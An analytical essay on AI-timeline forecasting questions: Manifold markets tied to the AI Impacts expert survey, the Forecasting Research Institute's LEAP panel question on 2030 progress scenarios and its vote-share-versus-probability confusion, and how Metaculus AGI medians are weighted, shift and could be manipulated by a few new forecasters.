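These markets depend on AI Impacts publishing the survey results. Manifold also had a market on whether AI Impacts would publish another ESPAI by the end of 2025. In December 2025, Manifold listed that market at 96%, beside the 2080 market.

Katja Grace had given traders some grounds for confidence. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked a forum on 28 July 2025 for recent surveys of AI researchers, and Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon". She said much the same in her FAQ on 31 October. In early January 2026, after the market's deadline, that FAQ was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog. Traders in the 5% market were still waiting for the results in late March, and the FAQ was still the newest post in May. The results had appeared by August, more than a year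 after Grace's forum reply.

If the market required results from a new survey, it should have resolved NO. On that reading, the price is hard to defend even without hindsight. Suppose publication was equally likely in every week. A 96% chance of publication during December would then require a chance of a little over half each week. At that rate, the probability of no publication between Grace's comment in July and the start of December would be less than 1 in 100,000. Traders could have had private news of a release date, but it is at least as plausible that the price was out of date, since the price in a thinly traded market can stay where the last trader left it long after the evidence has changed.

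A looser reading of the question could also justify the price. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper on the 2023 survey in late 2025, nearly two years after Grace and colleagues first posted it, so someone could argue that AI Impacts had published an ESPAI before the deadline. But "another" suggests a new survey, and the journal version gives the same dates of 2047 and 2116. The creator could have prevented this argument by requiring the first public results from a survey conducted after 2023.

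Traders who relied on AI Impacts' own record would have underestimated the delay. It posted the 2023 results less than three months after the survey and reported on the 2022 survey within the same year. The paper on the 2016 survey came out in May 2017. The team that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 was much slower, and its paper, *Forecasting AI Progress*, did not appear until 2022. NoemiD, a research fellow at the AI governance organisation GovAI, had told a forum that this follow-up to the first ESPAI would be posted "soon", and later promised that results from two further surveys would come "a lot faster this time round". Researchers' own estimates of when they will publish evidently do not justify a probability of 96%.

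The delay also exposed a gap in the 2080 market, whose description doesn't cover a survey that never appears. Let s be the chance that the results come out in time and r the chance that they give a date after 2080. If the creator would cancel the market without results, traders get their stakes back and a fair price is r. If the creator would resolve it NO, a fair price is

s · r.

The two prices are nearly the same when s is 96%, but the second is half the first when s is 50%. In that case, a trader who knew a lot about researchers' opinions could still lose by misjudging what the creator would do. Leo Gao's market on the average P(doom) for 2025 avoided this gap with its N/A rule.

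By August 2026 the 2024 answers were also getting old, and more recent forecasts were available for nearer milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from that spring, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. That milestone is far easier to reach than HLMI, so the forecast doesn't predict what the next ESPAI will find. The market on full automation will still resolve on the older answers.

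### A forecast of a survey in August 2025

The closest counterpart for HLMI is an older, less formal forecast from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum where people could ask others for forecasts. One user asked what the results would be if somebody repeated the 2016 survey's HLMI question in August 2025 and got a high response rate. The user listed ten groups whose answers might be interesting, including AI experts, economists, historians, leading Metaculus users and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records).

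A forecaster who worked at the research organisation Ought chose two of the groups, AI researchers and historians. AI researchers were the easiest because the 2016 results could serve as a starting point. Historians were interesting because the forecaster expected them to differ most from AI researchers. The forecaster spent about half an hour on this and called the result "pretty rough". With more time, they would have studied the 2016 survey's data and methods, then read other surveys about when AGI will arrive.

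The 2016 survey was a sensible place to start, but it would have been a poor guide to later opinion. In August 2025, HLMI would be 36 years away if the survey's date of 2061 still held, or 45 years away if the expected wait had stayed the same. By 2023 researchers' combined date was only 24 years away. Reading about the survey's methods might have helped more than the forecaster expected, because the request asked for the unweighted average of people's 50% dates, which AI Impacts doesn't use. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,310 years, although the median was 20. In a group of 1,000 people, a single answer of a million years adds 1,000 years to the mean. Calculated as the request specified, the average date from the 2023 answers would have been about the year 3333.

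AI Impacts did not run the survey in 2025. Its nearest wave was in 2024, and the large 2025 survey from University College London asked researchers about their worries rather than dates. The request asked only what a repeat would find if there were one, so the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Metaculus would annul a formal question of this kind because its assumption had failed. Substituting the 2024 results would change both the date and the statistic that the forecaster had agreed to predict.

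## A panel asked to predict its own vote on AI progress in 2030

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), unlike traders in the ESPAI markets, have tried to predict their own group's answers. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. It corrected the wording within a month, after two readers objected.

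### The panel and the three scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on LEAP's first three surveys. A total of 339 experts completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute surveys the same people roughly once a month, so it can see whose opinions change and, as questions resolve, who was right. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

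For the question about 2030, panelists had to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An ability counts only if using it costs no more than paying a human professional for the same working time and, in most cases, if the AI is at least as reliable as the professional.

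| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student's, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI handles almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
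| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Cars can drive themselves anywhere a person can | Self-driving cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Housework | Robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do these jobs in any US home as fast as most people | Robots do them in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

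Panelists who agree on the facts can still vote for different scenarios, because AI could easily reach the rapid level in software while robots stay at the slow one. The institute warned panelists about such mixtures and told them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. One panelist predicted rapid progress in most fields but not in robotics, and expected public perceptions to stay divided because AI would keep failing at tasks close to those it did well.

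In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress to date and will resolve the question using the shares of the vote. But it has committed to running LEAP for only "at least three years" from 2025. If the panel no longer exists or has changed a lot, the institute will recruit another with 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry staff and 10% economists. The experts in the first three surveys included twice that share of economists and far fewer computer scientists. This may not matter much, since Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the professions' forecasts.

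A bigger uncertainty is who will vote in 2030. The second wave of the survey was completed by 23% fewer experts than the first. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. The institute gives them less weight in its analysis, which hardly changes the results, but the resolution criteria don't specify whether it will weight the 2030 votes.

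Panelists can also influence the result they are predicting, but in a panel of 339, one vote changes a share by only about 0.3 percentage points. A panelist who predicted a low share for "rapid" would therefore gain very little by voting against it.

On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Superforecasters expected 14% to choose "rapid", and the public expected 26%. A quarter of the experts expected 10% or less of the panel to choose "rapid", while another quarter expected 30% or more.

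### How a share of votes became a probability

In the original report, Murphy and colleagues described the question in several incompatible ways. In the summary, they described it as a forecast of what "the average LEAP panelist" would say, and in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. In the main text, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. They described the question correctly, as asking for a proportion of the panel, only in the appendices.

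The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum shortened this to a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, omitting the words about the closest match. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* likewise presented the figure as the odds experts gave to rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, so people who expected very little had no suitable option. The description might also have led respondents to treat major advances as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower futures too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which Bouchard considered close to AGI. If people can disagree this much about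 one description in 2025, the panel is unlikely to vote unanimously in 2030.

The author agreed to add the missing words about the best match but defended presenting the shares as probabilities. On 20 November 2025, ten days after the report came out, Bouchard explained why a predicted share differs from a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure may both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

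Another forum user, titotal, continued the argument with the institute. By 2 December, the institute had changed both the report and its forum post, which now stated that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the corrected wording in a commentary later that month.

The new sentence matches the question, but it still makes the forecasts sound more definite than they may be. A panelist who thinks the share will be either very high or very low might sensibly enter a number in between without expecting the result to be close to it.

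### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

A panelist could be forecasting the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will get the most votes, or the share of votes it will get. The institute asked for the share. An example from titotal shows the difference if all other outcomes are treated as "not rapid".

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if progress is not. Murphy and colleagues score forecasts of this type by squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. If the panelist answers *a*, the penalty they should expect is

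0.23 × (90 − *a*)² + 0.77 × (20 − *a*)².

This is smallest when *a* is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36.

The panelist should therefore answer 36%, even though they give rapid progress only a 23% chance and don't expect 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" in either future. Answering 23% would raise the expected penalty from about 868 to 1,039.

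If the institute instead used absolute error, which is the size of the gap without squaring, the panelist's best answer would be the median of the results they expect. That median is 20%, because they think there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. Their expected error would be about 16 percentage points, compared with 25 if they answered 36%.

The scoring rule also resolves a puzzle that Bouchard raised about Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted again. Bouchard thought that a person who gave an eruption a 51% chance should answer 100%, and that a person who gave it a 49% chance should answer 0%. This is correct under absolute error. Under squared error, the best answers match the probabilities, 51% and 49%, because volcanologists will almost all agree on whether the volcano has erupted.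 AI experts are much less likely to agree on whether progress has been rapid.

The panelists could hardly have worked this out from the question. It mentioned an "intersubjective metric" (a score based on how people's answers compare with one another's) and referred them to the instructions to find the methods the institute might use. The report's appendix gives squared error as the rule for single-number forecasts, and a footnote rules out intersubjective resolution for the first three surveys.

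Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. In titotal's example, an answer of 36% keeps the expected penalty low but is certain to miss by at least 16 points. A forecaster who cared only about finishing first might do better to guess 20% or 90%.

The chance that "rapid" gets the most votes is also different. If the shares are certain to be 90% or 20%, "rapid" wins only if progress is rapid, so the chance is 23%. But titotal also considers a panel that can be wrong as a group. If the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it is not, the chance that "rapid" wins is 36%. If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the chance is 28%.

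A more extreme case shows that a forecast of an option's vote share may reveal little about its chance of winning. Suppose a panelist is certain that the vote will match the experts' average forecast of 23% for "rapid", 49% for "moderate" and 28% for "slow". This panelist would answer 23% for "rapid" but give it no chance of winning.

### What an answer of 23% implies

The correction that turns a market price on a body's statement into a probability of the event also works here, if the panelist has given the best answer under squared error. For someone who expects shares of 90% and 20%, as in titotal's example, an answer of 23% implies a probability of rapid progress of

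(23 − 20) / (90 − 20) ≈ 4%.

| Expected share for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share if it is not | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The institute didn't ask for either expected share, so someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely could give the same answer as someone who puts its chance above one in three. Averaging the experts' answers doesn't solve this, because each expert may have a different view of the panel.

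Still, the original wording probably overstated the experts' confidence in rapid progress, if they understood the question. If 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress, an answer of 23% implies that they thought its probability was below 23%, as long as more than about 3% would choose "rapid" by mistake after slower progress. A few mistaken votes seem likely, because the three scenarios are long and there is no agreed way to weigh robots against software.

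A lower estimate would strengthen the institute's broader argument. Murphy and colleagues used the 23% figure to show that their experts expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that the error had no large effect on its findings, since each rested on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence of the overall conclusion, but not of the 23% figure. The question mattered to readers who wanted an overall picture, because titotal counted only two to five of the 18 questions as dealing with AI progress broadly.

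### Why the institute asked about the panel

The institute wanted a question it could score. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, but they can still count the panel's votes. Scores let the institute reward careful forecasts and identify the most accurate panelists.

Karger's other defence concerned Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say progress is rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict the panel's vote still gives him a reason to think about what other experts will say, and the institute can reward him if he gets it right. This would separate a person's own opinion from their forecast of the group's opinion.

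But Bob can vote too, and if one panelist in ten is like him, "rapid" will get at least 10% of the vote however little AI improves. A good forecaster will allow for that, so the forecast will depend on what they believe about both AI progress and how many panelists are like Bob. In another of titotal's examples of this problem, two people both expect "rapid" to get half the vote, one because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, the other because they think the panel will vote at random.

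Another reason to ask about other people, according to a commenter, is that respondents may be more honest when they don't have to state an unpopular opinion as their own. This could matter for a panel of prominent experts, but their forecasts of the vote would still not be the same as their beliefs about AI.

The report's author also cited earlier work on scoring forecasts without waiting for the event. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski and colleagues (2017) replace the missing outcome with a stand-in, such as the average forecast of other people. Suppose the stand-in has an expected value of *m* and a variance of *v*. A forecaster who reports *p* then expects a squared error of (*p* − *m*)² + *v*, which is smallest when *p* equals *m*. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they expect the stand-in to be, which matches their honest forecast only if they expect the stand-in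 to be right on average. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to predict the typical forecast of another group given the same task. If each group expects the other to try to be accurate, an honest estimate is a natural choice for both, although forecasters who share a mistake can also score well.

These methods don't justify reading the LEAP shares as probabilities. Both compare a forecast with other people's forecasts of the same event. If the others give rapid progress a 23% chance, the target is 23%, which is a probability. In LEAP, the target is the share of people who will choose "rapid" after seeing what happened. If that share were 90%, it wouldn't mean that rapid progress had been 90% likely.

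The institute could also have asked for opinions it couldn't score, as it did with another question in the same survey. That question asked panelists for the probability that AI would reach each level of a scale of technological impact by 2040. The scale ran from the impact of a successful windscreen wiper brand to that of the rise of humans. The institute told panelists that the question would never resolve because it was too subjective, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

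### Whether panelists answered the question

The arithmetic assumes that panelists forecast the vote share, but some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted in a forum comment that he had made this mistake, and the report's text also confuses the two.

The question was easy to misread. It ran to about three and a half pages, including its scenarios, and did not end with a reminder that panelists were predicting votes. After comparing three scenarios, a panelist could have written down how likely each one seemed instead of predicting the vote. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis because people had interpreted it in opposite ways.

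The panelists' written explanations are less conclusive. One panelist gave AGI a roughly 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Few of the published excerpts discuss how the panel would vote. But the excerpts don't show how many panelists misread the question, because anyone forecasting the vote has to think about AI first, and Murphy and colleagues chose the excerpts to illustrate arguments about AI progress.

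The public's answers are also hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues described this as one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than experts did, but the public could have given these answers without being more optimistic about AI. The public may have been less sure how the panel would vote. Someone with no idea might give each scenario a third of the votes, and the public's 26% for "rapid" is closer to a third than the experts' 23% or the superforecasters' 14%. The public could also have misread the question more often.

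The corrected wording is right only if every panelist forecast the share. Some may have misread the question and given their own probability, which the original wording described more accurately, except that it left out the words about the best match. The published average probably mixes the two kinds of answer, and the institute can't separate them without asking the panelists what they meant.

### Better questions

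To replace the question, titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each would get the most votes. Panelists would also estimate what percentage of the panel would agree with them if they themselves judged that progress had been rapid, and do the same for the other scenarios. The institute could then compare panelists' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel.

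The question about agreement would be harder to score than titotal suggested, because it depends on the panelist's own judgement in 2030. The institute could solve this by scoring only the forecast for the scenario the panelist eventually votes for. Even then, the answers wouldn't fully explain a forecast of the vote. A panelist who expects 70% of the panel to recognise moderate progress may expect the other 30% to say "slow" or to say "rapid". Adding questions would also lengthen an already long survey, which the report's author warned could make the answers worse.

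The simplest alternative is to ask for people's own probabilities and accept that nobody can score them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this with nearly the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They wanted to know how much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects came from disagreement about AI itself, which they could not have learned from forecasts of a panel's vote. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%.

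The LEAP experts had expected 72% of panelists to choose one of those two scenarios. The wording could explain the gap of about 11 percentage points if some panelists choose a faster scenario than the facts support. But the LEAP figure covers all four professions, and the economists came from a different sample, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

### How the institute asked in 2026

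In its April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive and how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial AI system had to beat highly skilled professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put that probability of agreement at 80%.

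This wording is clearer than the 2025 question because it asks for a probability and specifies a majority. But it still concerns the panel's opinion, and the institute's heading announced that most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The heading left out the panel's agreement, and it also left out the condition attached to the date. Experts gave 2050 as their median on the assumption that a majority would agree at some point before 2100. If one treats the median answers as a single person's forecast, the chance of a majority by 2050 is

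0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The same forecast gives a 60% chance by 2065, because experts put the conditional chance by then at 75%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% after 2050, probably in the late 2050s.

In the survey that followed in May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. The median expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. Panelists no longer had to guess how anyone would vote, but the institute will have to decide which scenario came true to score these forecasts. That problem had led it to ask about votes.

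Nobody can yet score the 2025 question, because the panel will not vote until December 2030. The same is true of a question in LEAP's second survey about what percentage of expert panelists will regard hallucination, shallow reasoning and other weaknesses as serious limitations of AI at the end of 2030. Questions that rely on outside data can be tested much sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its report on that survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

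## Questions that resolve on a later Metaculus forecast of AGI

Metaculus's community prediction can change whenever somebody enters a forecast, whereas LEAP's panel will vote only once, in December 2030. A question about what the median date for AGI will be in six months, or about when that median will first fall before 2030, could therefore resolve quickly, and anyone could check the answer on the site.

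Very few such questions seem to exist. In 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus, of which 41 asked for a date and seven of those had resolved. Dillon took early resolution as a sign of fast AI progress, except for one "meta question", which he linked to without giving its wording. The exception would make sense if the question asked when a forecast would change, because a forecast can change early in either direction. In mid-2026, Metaculus listed about twenty questions related to AGI, such as who will develop it and whether humans will be extinct five years later, but none of them resolves on a later median forecast.

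Some Manifold markets refer to Metaculus forecasts but resolve on something else. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* "resolves once the Metaculus question resolves", and it resolves NO if the market's creator is then comfortable calling the successful system AGI. The price was 76% after seven people had traded, so they mostly expected a system to pass Metaculus's tests without the creator being comfortable calling it AGI. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. Its description quotes a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025, which implied a chance of more than 50% by the end of the year, but the market later traded at 29%.

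The best-known forecast of a later median was informal. In April 2022, after Metaculus's date for AGI had moved about five years closer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, mocked the change and asked what Metaculus would predict its own forecast to be in three years. When the date moved closer again, he claimed a successful prediction, "if something of a meta one". Other forum users objected that he had never given a date or a probability, so nobody could score his prediction.

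### The two AGI questions

People who quote Metaculus on AGI usually mean one of two questions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. Both require a single system that can pass every test and explain its own actions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a mid-2023 news article.

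The weak question's tests include a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The Decoder also mentions the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, which the system has to read from images, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it has to explore all 24 rooms. The training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That condition is hard to meet for systems trained on much of the internet, and companies have little reason to reveal whether they meet it.

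The stricter question has four main tests, three of which appear in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and exchange text, images and audio with it. With suitable robotic hardware, it has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. It also has to average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic subjects. The fourth test is to solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

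A system could do most office work and still fail to build the car, so the stricter question may resolve well after many people think AGI has arrived. Some forecasters may also ignore the tests and enter a date for their own idea of AGI. That would make the median a worse forecast of when the question will resolve, but this matters less to someone predicting the median itself, as long as forecasters keep misreading the question in the same way.

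The rules also leave room for judgement. According to Our World in Data (2023), a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the weak question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question then resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the system, which may be long before the vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the stricter question, allows the same kind of vote to resolve it even without a demonstration or a statement. A ruling could therefore resolve either source question with little warning.

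### How a few new forecasts can move the median

To calculate the community prediction for a date, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast. It leaves out bots by default, along with anyone who has withdrawn. It numbers the forecasts from 1 for the oldest to *n* for the newest, and gives forecast number *i* a weight proportional to

e^√*i*.

It then averages everyone's probability distributions using these weights and publishes the median of the result.

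Newer forecasts get much more weight than older ones. The stricter question had about 1,900 forecasters in mid-2026. With that many, the newest forecast has about 1.2% of the total weight, more than 20 times an equal share. The newest 59 forecasts have half the weight, and the newest 200 have about 91%. The number of forecasters shown on the page is therefore a poor guide to how many people determine the median.

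Forecasters use a rule of thumb that about √*n* new forecasts are enough to move the community prediction substantially when *n* people have already forecast. The formula explains why. If √*n* people join, the total rises to *n* + √*n*, and

√(*n* + √*n*) ≈ √*n* + ½.

The older forecasts then keep a share of about e^(−½), or 61%, and the new ones make up the other 39%. When the stricter question had 298 forecasters in 2022, the rule gave about 18 new forecasts, which could arrive within a few days.

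Suppose a Manifold market resolves on the stricter question's median on a single day. In mid-2026, the community prediction gave AGI a 25% chance by 26 March 2028 and a 50% chance by 8 November 2030. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it is about 32% by the end of 2028. Now 44 new people read about an impressive robot and each enter an 80% chance by the end of 2028. They are only 2% of the forecasters but have 40% of the weight, so the combined probability is

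0.60 × 32% + 0.40 × 80% ≈ 51%.

The median has moved almost two years earlier, to just before the end of 2028. If another 44 people then join and share the original view, the first group's weight falls to 24% and the combined probability to about 44%, which puts the median after 2028 again. The market's result could depend on whether the chosen day falls before or after the second group joins, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind.

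A market is easier to manipulate when its threshold is close to the median. In mid-2026, the median was less than two months short of 2031. For a market on whether it will be before 2031, the same rough arithmetic suggests that two or three new forecasters who gave AGI no chance before then could have pushed the median past the threshold. A trader could do this deliberately with a few friends and restore honest forecasts the next day. This would have almost no effect on their Metaculus scores, which are averaged over the life of the question, and the question is scheduled to stay open until 2199. A market that used the average of the daily medians over a month would be much harder to manipulate.

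The median can also move when nobody has a new opinion. In an example from Metaculus, the community prediction on a yes-or-no question drops from 60% to 50% because one of three forecasters withdraws. People can also "reaffirm" an old forecast, which resubmits the same numbers as a new forecast and so restores their weight.

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the community prediction as "robust", but *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, by an employee of the company, calls the underlying median "a bit jumpy". The employee recalculated community predictions on yes-or-no questions, leaving out one forecaster at a time. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the accuracy score by no more than 2%, but even with over 100 forecasters, one person could sometimes change it by 5–10%. Some of the larger effects came from people who entered the existing community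 prediction as their own forecast. According to the employee, such forecasts can make the median slower to respond to later ones.

### How far the medians have moved

The stricter question's median was 2032 in August 2020, within days of the question opening, and had risen to 2047 by October 2021. In 2022 it fell from 2043 to 2039 in one week and soon reached 2036. By September it was back at 2043.

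The weak question's median moved even further, from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to a mid-2023 article in The Decoder. The article also gives mid-2057 as the stricter question's median a year earlier, but this doesn't fit the dates of 2036 to 2043 that forecasters quoted during 2022, so the table uses the forecasters' dates.

| When | Weak question's median | Change | Stricter question's median | Change |
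|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | | | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | | | 2047 | 15 years later |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | | June 2036 | 11 years sooner |
| September 2022 | | | July 2043 | 7 years later |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | 17 years sooner | October 2031 | 12 years sooner |
| Late 2024 | October 2026 | 9 months later | January 2032 | 3 months later |
| February 2025 | | | April 2030 | 21 months sooner |
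| August 2025 | April 2027 | 6 months later | | |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 12 months later | August 2032 | 28 months later |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | 7 months sooner | November 2030 | 21 months sooner |

The late 2024 figures for both the weak question and the stricter one come from Metaculus, and the March 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki.

A persistence forecast for the stricter question would have missed the next median in the table by an average of 6.4 years. The average miss was 11 years up to mid-2023 and a year and a half afterwards. For the weak question, the average was about four years over the whole period but less than nine months after mid-2023. The gaps between readings vary from two months to well over a year, so these averages don't measure the error over any fixed period.

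Even in the calmer years, the date of the reading mattered. Longterm Wiki recorded a median of April 2033 for the stricter AGI question on 26 February 2026. By 15 March the median was seven months earlier, and by the middle of the year it was November 2030. But the median for the weak AGI question hardly moved in the summer of 2025. It was 2 May 2027 in July, according to Metaculus, and 19 April 2027 in August.

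Over six years, persistence would have done surprisingly well on the stricter question. Someone who guessed in August 2020 that the median would still be 2032 in mid-2026 would have missed by less than two years, although the median had been as late as 2047 in between. Assuming instead that AGI would still be about 12 years away, as in the first forecast, would have given 2038, more than seven years too late. Researchers' dates in ESPAI also jumped between 2022 and 2023, but AI Impacts has published too few surveys to show whether they swung back and forth in the same way.

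Yudkowsky's three-year question would have resolved in April 2025. The median forecast on Metaculus's stricter AGI question was in the late 2030s when he asked it and about 2030 three years later. A prediction that the median would stay the same would have been six to nine years too late, so he was right if he meant that the forecast date would become much earlier.

Extrapolating the trend would have been a mistake, however. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the median had drifted later during 2021 and then fallen steeply in 2022 and 2023. Another fitted a line to the forecasts since the start of 2022, found that the date was coming forward by 16 years every year, and calculated that AGI would arrive at Halloween 2023. If AGI is ten years away and the date comes forward by 16 years a year, the gap shrinks by 17 years a year, including the year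 that passes, and closes in about seven months. But the steep fall stopped, and the median for the stricter question moved by only three months between mid-2023 and late 2024.

### Forecasting a later median

Today's median is the natural first estimate of the later median. A trusted forecast should not move in a predictable direction, because anyone who could predict the move would already have a reason to make it in their own forecast.

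This reasoning applies strictly to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2030. A median date can be expected to slip if AGI fails to arrive, even when every forecaster is perfectly rational. In late 2024, the community prediction gave weak AGI a 25% chance by 1 September 2025. If that date passed without it, only 75% of the original probability would remain. The new median would then be the date by which the old forecast had reached

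25% + ½ × 75% = 62.5%.

That date was around the start of 2028, if the probability rose steadily between the old median of October 2026 and the 75% date of May 2029. The actual median in August 2025 was April 2027, only six months later than the old one, while the passing of time alone would have moved it by 15 months. Forecasters may have seen encouraging progress in AI, or they may have been slow to remove the probability they had given to dates that had passed. Some may also have thought that an existing system already qualified, since the question can resolve to a past date.

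The same calculation for the mid-2026 forecast gives a median of about October 2028 in late September 2026, if nobody had met the criteria by then and nothing else had changed. Someone who was forecasting the weak question's median for that autumn, and who thought the question would still be open, should therefore have started from a date about a year later than the median on the site and then adjusted for the news they expected.

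Past proportional changes in the wait are a better guide to the width of the range than past changes in years, because a median only four years away cannot come forward by 12. The wait on the stricter question went from about 12 years in August 2020 to 26 in October 2021, and from 21 years in September 2022 to eight in mid-2023. Across all eight changes in the table, a typical move multiplied or divided the wait by about 1.7. The wait was 4.4 years in mid-2026, so a typical move would change it to between 2.6 and 7.5 years, which puts the next median between about the start of 2029 and the start of 2034. The range extends further on the late side, and about a third of results should fall outside it if future changes resemble past ones.

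Dillon's study is another reason not to make the range too narrow. He compared 16 numerical results with the community's forecasts a quarter of the way through each question's life. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about eight of the results should have fallen within the middle half of the forecast range. Only two did, and both were counts of research papers, which are fairly easy to predict from past trends. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would capture two or fewer results only about once in 500 times.

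The errors had no clear direction. Eight results implied faster or less safe AI progress than forecast, and eight implied slower or safer progress. On the yes-or-no questions, forecasters expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen and 11 did, which Dillon treated as weak evidence that they expected faster progress than occurred. Moving a forecast of the median later on that basis would be unwise, particularly because the medians on the weak and stricter AGI questions both moved sharply earlier in the two years after his study. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also describes a March 2023 analysis that found forecasts on some AI questions were less accurate than Metaculus forecasts in general. Accuracy was worse on AI questions with more updates, so frequent revision doesn't make a median more reliable.

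New users can change the median without any existing forecaster changing their mind. During one month in 2022, the number of forecasters on the stricter question rose from 284 to 354 while its median date moved several years earlier. One forum user suspected that alarm on the forums about new AI papers had attracted people who already expected AGI soon. In late 2024, the median on the weaker question moved from 11 December 2026 to 14 October 2026 as the number of forecasters rose from 1,554 to 1,581. Those 27 newcomers could have had about 30% of the weight in the median. Events that attract visitors to the question therefore matter when forecasting a future median, as does progress in AI.

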